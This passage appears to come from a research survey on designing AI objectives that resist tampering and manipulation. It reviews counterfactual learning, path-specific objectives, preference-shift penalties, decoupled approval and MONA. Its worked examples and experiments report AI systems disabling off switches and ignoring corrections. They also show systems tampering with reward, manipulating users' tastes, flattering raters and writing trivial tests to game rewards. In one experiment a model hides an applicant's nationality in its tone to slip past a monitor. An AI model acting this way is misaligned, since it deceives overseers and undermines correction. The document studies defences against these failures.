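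By 2025 Herd thought the approach was harder than he had first believed, though probably still easier than giving a system human values. A system that values the next instruction has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it would receive no more instructions afterward. It also needs a rule against coercing people into giving instructions. Herd therefore suggests standing orders in order of priority: first, shut down if told to; second, stay open to future instructions; third, carry out the most recent one. He admits that this feels like "a clumsy hack" but notes that current language models handle ranked goals fairly well.

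The ranking does remove the system's incentive to make instructions easy to fulfill, because staying open to instructions isn't the same as fulfilling many of them. But "open" needs a definition that excludes steering the person who gives the instructions, and Herd doesn't give one. He also considers having the system shut down if it estimates that the chance its user would want that is above some threshold. The system would then have to estimate the user's wishes again, so anything that affects the estimate would also affect whether it keeps running.

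### Refusing updates in theory and accepting them in practice

Hudson builds the habit of ignoring changes into the reward itself. The agent gets its reward at once, for each action, and the amount is what it predicts the action would have achieved for its original goal if it could refuse every update for free. It also gets a small bonus δ for accepting updates:

R(s, a, i) = Q(s, a, refuse) + δ × [i = accept]

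Here Q is the predicted long-run value of action a in state s, and i is the agent's choice to accept or refuse updates. The bracket is 1 if the agent accepts and 0 if it refuses.

Take an assistant that has a task worth 10 and a human who will ask it to stop. It can unplug the off switch, which loses it 1, and it can separately decide whether to heed her. With δ = 0.5, the values are:

| Assistant's choice | Original goal | Transformed goal |
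|---|---|---|
| Do the task and ignore her | 10 | 10 |
| Unplug the switch and ignore her | 9 | 9 |
| Unplug the switch and heed her | 9 | 9.5 |
| Do the task and heed her | 0 | 10.5 |

Heeding her with the switch connected is the worst choice under the original goal and the best under the transformed one. Hudson proves that the transformation works for any goal that doesn't value refusing updates for its own sake. Hudson also proves that, under a further condition on how the world responds to the agent's goal, performance doesn't suffer as long as nobody sends an update. In two gridworld experiments, agents learned the transformed goals and behaved as the theory predicts.

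The protection against influence depends on influence taking effort or resources from the agent. Hudson notes in a footnote that the transformed goal doesn't strictly discourage an action that prevents updates without using any, and recommends setting up the channel for updates so that disrupting it takes a lot. Engineers can do that for a switch, but it is harder to do for a person, because a reassuring sentence takes no more effort to write than a worrying one. The assistant is then indifferent between the two, and some unrelated detail of its training may determine which one it writes. Hudson also says that the transformation doesn't make an agent keep people informed, which has to come from the goal that the designers start with.

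### What the agent gives up by ignoring changes

An agent that plans for changes to its objective would protect the objective from software faults and intruders for the same reason it protects it from the user. An agent that ignores such changes doesn't protect its objective from any of these, because it plans as if the objective will never change. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the two agents depends on whether it matters more that the agent protects its objective from accidents or that the user can change it.

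It also fails to prepare for corrections it could easily foresee. Suppose the human tells the assistant to empty a room full of files. Under that instruction, throwing them away is worth 10, and moving them to storage is worth 9 because it takes longer. There is a 20% chance that she will ask for the files tomorrow, and having them would then be worth 20 to her. A value learner compares 10 with 9 + 0.2 × 20 = 13 and stores them. The assistant that ignores changes compares 10 with 9 and throws them away, even if it is certain she will ask. Everitt and colleagues expect value learners to be more careful about such side effects because they plan for several possible objectives.

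She could prevent the loss by adding "and keep anything I might need", but the instruction would be longer and she would still have to foresee her own changes of mind.

### Keeping the person in charge

In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) propose models whose overriding objective is to empower particular people to guide, correct and control them. Herd thinks this is probably a better target than instruction-following, because a system that wants people to be able to correct it has no reason to stop them from changing its last instruction. He doubts that developers will choose it.

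Harms has tried to define this empowerment mathematically. In his definition, a person has power to the extent that acting on her own values, rather than on randomly chosen ones, leads to outcomes that are better by her values. A queen whose servants read her face and bring her favourite dish whatever she orders has no power by this measure, even though she gets what she wants. A value learner with a perfect model of her could treat her the same way. If it instead steered her into ordering whatever is easiest to cook, she would also have no power, because her order would no longer depend on her values.

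An AI that maximized this measure of her power would change what she wants if that gave her more power, so Harms multiplied power by a factor that shrinks as her values move away from what they would have been if the AI had done nothing. He acknowledged that this also discourages harmless influence, such as talking with her about the history of philosophy, and might even lead an AI to undo what she had learned from the conversation. The same problem left Diana on the couch. He later abandoned the formula because he found that an AI could score well on it by making the world terrible according to most people's values.

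One reader proposed that each instruction come with its own allowance of influence. "Teach me about philosophy" would permit as much influence as an ordinary lesson has, and the AI would prefer typical ways of carrying out the request over ways that change the person unusually much or little. Harms thought something like this might work, but worried that an AI could use the allowance badly, for example by trading it to a propagandist who rewards AIs for brainwashing their users.

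Nobody has shown whether a trained model would behave as Harms hopes. When he spoke to the 80,000 Hours Podcast in October 2025, he knew of essentially no empirical work on the proposal, whether benchmarks, training runs or papers.

### The case for staying uncertain

Russell's concern about influence extends beyond robots that resist being switched off to social media algorithms. Everitt and colleagues credit him with the hypothesis that these algorithms influence their users' emotional state to get more likes. They add that, if he is right and the algorithms are meant to serve useful content, present-day systems already tamper with their reward process. Such an algorithm aims to get likes. A system that is uncertain what its users want could instead treat a like it got by upsetting someone as poor evidence of what they want. An assistant that tries to fulfill as many instructions as possible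 has the same problem as the algorithm, because it can gain by influencing what the user asks for. An assistant that carries out only the present instruction, and ignores later changes, avoids the problem because its goal doesn't depend on what the user says next.

Hudson objects that the off-switch result applies only to an AI already trying to maximize the human's utility, which nobody knows how to build, whereas the transformation works even when the AI's goal is wrong. This is an advantage while goals are unreliable. Everitt and colleagues point out that a value learner with a bad model of the human may wrongly dismiss a correction as uninformative.

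They suggest combining the two designs. The assistant would learn what the human wants, ask questions and prepare for her corrections, but it would ignore the possibility that somebody might change its learning method. If the learning went wrong, she could replace the method with one that always returns the present objective, and the assistant would have no reason to resist. This also eases the problem that Armstrong and colleagues found with learning rules that people can revise later, because the assistant would plan by its current rule and gain nothing from steering the people who might revise it. It would also gain nothing from helping them, so they would have to notice for themselves that the learning had gone wrong.

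## Objectives that ignore the agent's influence on the human

An agent that ignores later changes to its instructions has nothing to gain from influencing those changes, but it also doesn't prepare for corrections it could foresee. Designers can instead let the agent keep learning from the human and change how its objective counts the agent's influence on her. Some objectives leave that influence out of the score, and others penalize it.

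### The message she would have written

Armstrong and colleagues introduce counterfactual learning with the example of a reward written in an envelope. An agent whose goal is to maximize whatever reward somebody wrote there an hour ago can't rig this goal, because it can't change the past. If the goal is instead to maximize the reward that somebody will write there in an hour, the agent can write the reward itself. In the counterfactual version, the goal is to maximize the reward that somebody would have written in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still put its own message in the envelope, but it learns nothing from that message about what the person would have written.

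The same change works for any learning rule ρ. The designers choose a fixed default policy π, such as staying switched off. For each environment μ, they ask which histories the default would lead to and apply the old rule to those:

P(R | η_π, μ) = Σ_h P(h | π, μ) P(R | h, ρ)

The agent's real actions do not appear on the right-hand side, so the goal depends only on the environment. The new process is therefore uninfluenceable, no matter how riggable the old one was. The counterfactual agent in the career gridworld is an example.

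This approach also removes the assistant's reason to ask the leading question. An assistant that predicted the human's answers correctly, but took every yes at face value, preferred to ask it. Suppose that assistant's goal is instead to do whatever she would have said in reply to the neutral question. Asking the neutral question reveals that answer, so the assistant expects 0.5 × 10 = 5 from asking it. After a yes to the leading question, the chance that she would have said yes to the neutral one is only 0.54 (if her two answers are independent given what she wants). The assistant therefore expects 0.8 from the leading question, and it asks the neutral one.

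The counterfactual learner does so without knowing how often her answers are wrong. It only has to predict what she would say, which it can learn from data. A direct learner needs to know her error rate, which it can't learn by watching her. The drawback of the counterfactual learner is that it accepts her mistakes. She gives the wrong answer to the neutral question 10% of the time, so the question is really worth 4 to her, not 5.

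Everitt and colleagues prove a guarantee much like the one for the direct learner (Claim 5). Under similar assumptions, the agent's only possible instrumental goal for its actual reward function is to make it more informative about the counterfactual one. In the gridworld with rocks and diamonds, suppose the default is to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how she corrects reward functions can predict that she would have changed its own to reward diamonds, and it pursues diamonds from then on.

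### Who picks the default, and what it misses

The default policy determines whose answer counts and under what conditions. If it includes a leading question, the person's answer to that question becomes the goal. If the default is that nobody switched the assistant on, the person may never have thought about the matter. The choice of default therefore determines much of what the human model determines for a direct learner, and data can't settle either choice.

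The agent also has to estimate the updates the human would give in the imagined world, which it can observe only if it acts as it does in that world. Everitt and colleagues say it can learn to do this if stable causal processes produce the human's updates and work the same way in the real and imagined worlds. That is plausible for a note she would have written at noon today, but much less so after a year in which the assistant has helped decide what she reads and whom she meets.

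Even a perfect estimate of what she would have written can lead the assistant to ignore a real correction. Suppose its default is to stay off until noon, after which she would have written "clear the archive". Instead, the assistant spends the morning opening boxes. She notices audit papers in one and writes "keep everything". The assistant knows she wouldn't have seen the papers if it had been off, so her note doesn't change its estimate. It clears the archive and counts this as worth 10, although she loses 10. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that such an agent may ignore an update that the default policy would not have prompted.

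Shutdown requests have the same problem. People usually press the off switch because of something the assistant has done, and they would have no such reason to press it if the assistant had followed a harmless default. The assistant therefore obeys the press only as far as it is evidence of what the person would have wanted under that default.

The assistant would be right to ignore the note if it had talked her into writing "keep everything" for its own convenience. The objective treats the two cases alike because both notes depart from the default. Designers could add "show her what is in the boxes" to the default, but only if they foresee that it matters.

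### Leaving one path out of the score

Counterfactual learning holds the agent's goal at its default value. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) do the same for any part of the world that an agent shouldn't use as a means to an end. They call a part delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. A person's political beliefs might be delicate, and so might a share price, since a trading agent that moved it on purpose could be breaking the law.

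The agent scores an action a by

E[U(a, Z_default)]

where U is its total reward and Z is the delicate part of the world. It predicts the results of its action as usual, except that it gives Z the values that Z would have had under a default action. In a causal diagram, this removes every chain of arrows that runs from the action through Z to the reward.

In the paper's example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the path, and the agent can push that person into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects 10. The path-specific agent scores every plan as if the person were still on the path, so pushing gains it nothing and it takes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way, because it plans from its current situation.

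Farquhar and his co-authors also consider an agent that acts at random one time in ten. It sometimes knocks the person into the river by accident and then deliberately takes the short path. They think designers will often want an agent to adapt like this. Such adaptation is more worrying when the delicate thing is a person's state of mind, because an assistant that accidentally makes someone dependent on it will then use that dependence.

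The designers can set the default by simulating a policy they trust, assuming a rule for how Z usually changes, or holding Z at its present value. An agent that judges the future by its present objective holds its own reward function fixed in this way, so Farquhar and colleagues count it as a special case. Another special case is a recommender that learns a user's tastes once and then treats them as fixed.

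Each of these objectives needs more than a change to the reward. Someone has to decide which parts of the world are delicate, and the system has to observe them at least partly, which is hard when they are a person's beliefs or moods. When the agent acts over more than one step, experiments alone can't measure how much of an action's effect passes through Z, so designers need a simulator or further assumptions about how the world works.

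### Influence without an incentive

An AI can still influence someone after its incentive to do so is removed. Farquhar and colleagues tested their objective on a simulated recommender that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike had built in 2020. In the simulation, users become more active when they get articles they like, and they grow more interested in whatever they see. The simulation repeatedly replaces the least successful recommenders with copies of the most successful ones, which favours recommenders that make their users predictable.

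The researchers marked the users' tastes as delicate and scored each recommender as if those tastes had followed a default course. Tastes still drifted, but less than under ordinary training, and the recommendations stayed about as accurate. Even a recommender that chose articles at random changed users' tastes, and accurate ones changed them faster because they kept showing users the same topics.

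*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) applies the rule about chains of arrows to intentions as well as instrumental goals. An agent can't intentionally cause an outcome unless such a chain runs through it. A path-specific objective removes the chain, and so removes the intention in this technical sense. The agent's action still affects the person in the real world, but the objective doesn't count that effect.

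An agent that ignores an effect also has no reason to avoid it. Suppose a user clicks on ordinary articles 50% of the time. She clicks on outrage articles 52% of the time, but after seeing one she becomes cynical and clicks on everything only 30% of the time. Over ten steps, ordinary articles get 5 expected clicks and outrage gets 0.52 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.2, so a recommender that counts every effect shows ordinary articles. A path-specific recommender calculates as if her mood stayed fixed, which gives outrage 5.2 expected clicks. It therefore shows outrage, and she becomes cynical although nothing in its objective favours that. Utility indifference has a similar fault, since an indifferent agent puts no effort into keeping its own shutdown safe.

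The designers could take her mood off the list of delicate things. The recommender would then avoid outrage, but it would also gain from any change in her mood that made her click more.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a condition they call stability. A part of the world is stable if behaviour that isn't aimed at it rarely harms it. They compare something stable to a puzzle box that comes apart when pressed in the right spots but survives fumbling, or even use as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people already face influence from many directions. That argument is weaker for a person who talks mostly to one assistant. An example of harm can show that something is unstable, but nobody knows how to prove that it is stable.

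### Penalizing the shift

A penalty for changing people's preferences does count side effects. In the simulated recommender that moved users towards tastes it could satisfy, Carroll and colleagues measured the change by comparing each user's tastes with "safe" ones:

D = Σ_t E[r(x_t, u_t) − r(x_t, u_t^safe)]

Here x_t is the item that the user picked at step t, u_t is her taste at the time, and r is how well the item matches a taste. The safe tastes are either her initial ones or those she would have had after random content. Carroll and colleagues list a few changes in taste that they trust and treat departures from them as suspect, without claiming to know which changes are good.

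The scores reported earlier give these values of D:

| Recommender | Compared with initial tastes | Compared with tastes after random content |
|---|---|---|
| Next step only | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Long term | 7.6 | 8.6 |
| Long term, rewarded for all three scores | −0.9 | 0.7 |

The negative value means that the items suited the users' initial tastes slightly better than their current tastes. Since D depends only on how well items match tastes, a recommender that made a user angrier without changing what she likes to read would incur no penalty.

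A company can use D as a check before it releases a recommender, by predicting the recommender's effects from records of past users, or it can train the recommender to keep D small. This training can bring back an incentive to influence people, but towards the baseline. Suppose a recommender earns 5 points when an item suits a user's current taste and another 5 when it suits her initial one. She used to like jazz, and a friend has introduced her to opera. Playing opera earns 5 points a step, or 50 over ten steps. If one step of jazz would return her to her initial taste, playing jazz earns 5 points at first and 10 a step afterwards, for a total of 95. The recommender therefore gains by reversing a change in her taste that it didn't cause.

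Comparing her tastes with those she would have had without the recommender avoids this problem if the system can predict the friend's effect. The comparison would still penalize a recommender that had itself introduced her to opera. Carroll and colleagues say that any list of safe changes will probably be incomplete, so the method will penalize some harmless recommenders.

### Rating an action the agent did not take

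Besides changing a rater's preferences, an agent can get a better score by influencing the rater's judgement or the system that records it. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to train on ratings that the agent can corrupt.

At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks the human to rate the other. Training then makes the rated action more or less likely according to her rating. Her rating includes the long-term consequences she expects from the action, so the agent doesn't need to add up later rewards.

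Suppose an assistant can write an honest report or a flattering one. She would rate honesty 5 and flattery 2, but reading flattery puts her in such a good mood that she adds 10 to the next rating she gives:

| What the assistant does | Her rating if it asks about honesty | Her rating if it asks about flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the honest report | 5 | 2 |
| Writes the flattering report | 15 | 12 |

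In ordinary training, she rates the action the assistant took, so honesty gets 5, flattery gets 12, and training favours flattery. With decoupled approval, if each report is equally likely, honesty averages 10 and flattery averages 7. The difference is 3, as it would be if she had never read any flattery. The extra 10 points go to whichever action the assistant happens to ask about, so they don't favour flattery.

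The proof assumes that the corruption adds the same amount to every rating, which Uesato and colleagues acknowledge is too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise only their own ratings. Suppose flattery persuades her that flattery is good, adding 10 to its own rating while leaving honesty at 5. If the assistant flatters her with probability p, flattery gets an average rating of 2 + 10p, which is above 5 when p is more than 0.3. Training then increases flattery if p starts above 0.3 and reduces it if p starts below. Converting Bob to conspiracy theories is this kind of action, because it specifically raises his rating of conspiracy theories. Uesato and colleagues suspect that some guarantee would still hold if such actions were rare enough, but they haven't proved it.

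They tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The world stores the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, and the agent can push the blocks. The versions trained with policy gradients, a method that directly adjusts the probability of each action, appear below alongside agents trained on ordinary reward:

| What the agent learns from | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
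|---|---|---|
| Reward read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action it takes | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of an independently drawn action | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward that it can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The penalty failed because the agent learned to move each block a little at a time, which the detector often missed. Most of the improvement came from approval without long-term planning, which cut tampering from 78% to 18%. Those agents moved blocks they came across but didn't seek them out. Decoupling lowered the rate to 6%, the same as for the agent in the last row, which had nothing to gain from the blocks.

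The approval came from a network trained on the true reward, so the experiment assumes a rater who judges well. Real raters would find this harder because they would have to imagine the results of an action that nobody took. The agents also needed about 100 million steps of training, far more than people could rate.

An earlier design by Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) for question-answering systems separates influence from feedback more completely. As Uesato and colleagues describe it, the system trains only on answers that human supervisors never see. The answers people do read can still influence them, but their reactions are never used in training.

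### Training one step at a time

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", applies short horizons and human approval to language models. Training rewards each step for its immediate result plus an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be later, and never for what actually happens later. The model can still carry out long plans, but only by taking steps that look sensible to the overseer.

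Suppose an assistant first writes the checklist that the human will use to judge its work, and then does the work. A thorough checklist gets 8 points of approval, and work judged by it earns 6 on average. An easy checklist gets 5 points, but work judged by it always earns 10. Ordinary training adds the points from both steps, so it favours the easy checklist by 15 to 14. MONA scores the checklist only on the approval it gets, so it favours the thorough one by 8 to 5.

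One of the paper's experiments is close to this. A version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, and its code did badly on better tests it hadn't seen. With MONA, its measured reward was lower but its code was better, although both versions got the same feedback on each step.

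In another experiment, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey the nationality covertly through its tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances as leaving very little disposable income. A second model monitoring the summaries almost never flagged them. The model trained with MONA didn't do this, and it scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality. The researchers also accidentally ran a version that rewarded mentions of nationality. The ordinary model still conveyed it covertly, so it probably didn't learn to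 do so because of the monitor's penalty.

The overseer must not base approval on results. When the researchers let a frozen copy of the model finish the task and used its score as approval, the trained model again learned to pass on the nationality through the tone of the summary.

A MONA agent has no incentive to affect anything after the current step, such as a later rating or correction. But it does have an incentive to get approval for the current step, for instance by convincing a human rater that the step will turn out well. In the checklist example, if a persuasive defence of the easy version added 4 points to its approval, the easy version would win by 9 to 8. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA can't prevent sycophancy in single replies, the fault that led OpenAI to withdraw an update in 2025.

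In 2025, Liang and colleagues proposed reducing sycophancy by showing raters the simulated results of a reply before they judge it. This conflicts with MONA's rule against using results. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to keep the rule and give the overseer better tools for judging single steps.

Designers can also make the steps smaller, so that each is easier to judge, but the overseer then has to make more decisions. Short horizons help only if the overseer's judgement covers delayed harm, such as the trust a recommender loses by showing clickbait.

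The method also gives up strategies that no overseer would recognise as good. The paper's example is move 37 of the Go program AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought this loss outweighed the method's benefit for the systems of the time, and recommended better monitoring instead. They developed MONA for systems that can outwit their monitors.

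### What each design gives up

All the experiments in this section used simulated users, simulated raters or another model as the judge. They show that these objectives change what an agent learns, but they don't show how much influence it would still have over real people.

| Design | What it removes | What it assumes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual learning | The gain from changing which goal the agent learns | A good default policy, and an agent that can predict what the human would have said under it | The agent may ignore a real correction that the default wouldn't have prompted |
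| Path-specific objectives | The gain from changing whatever the designers mark as delicate | Designers can mark, observe and simulate it, and ordinary behaviour rarely harms it | The agent stops avoiding harmful side effects on it |
| Penalty for preference shift | Much of the gain from changing tastes, and some side effects | Measurable tastes and an acceptable baseline | About 30% of engagement in simulation, some good changes, and possibly an incentive to hold tastes in place |
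| Decoupled approval | The gain from actions that raise all ratings equally | Raters who can judge actions that nobody took | A great deal of feedback, with no guarantee against persuasion about one particular action |
| One-step training with approval | The gain from setting up later rewards or blocking later corrections | An overseer who can judge each step without seeing its results | Good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand, with persuasion still possible within a step |
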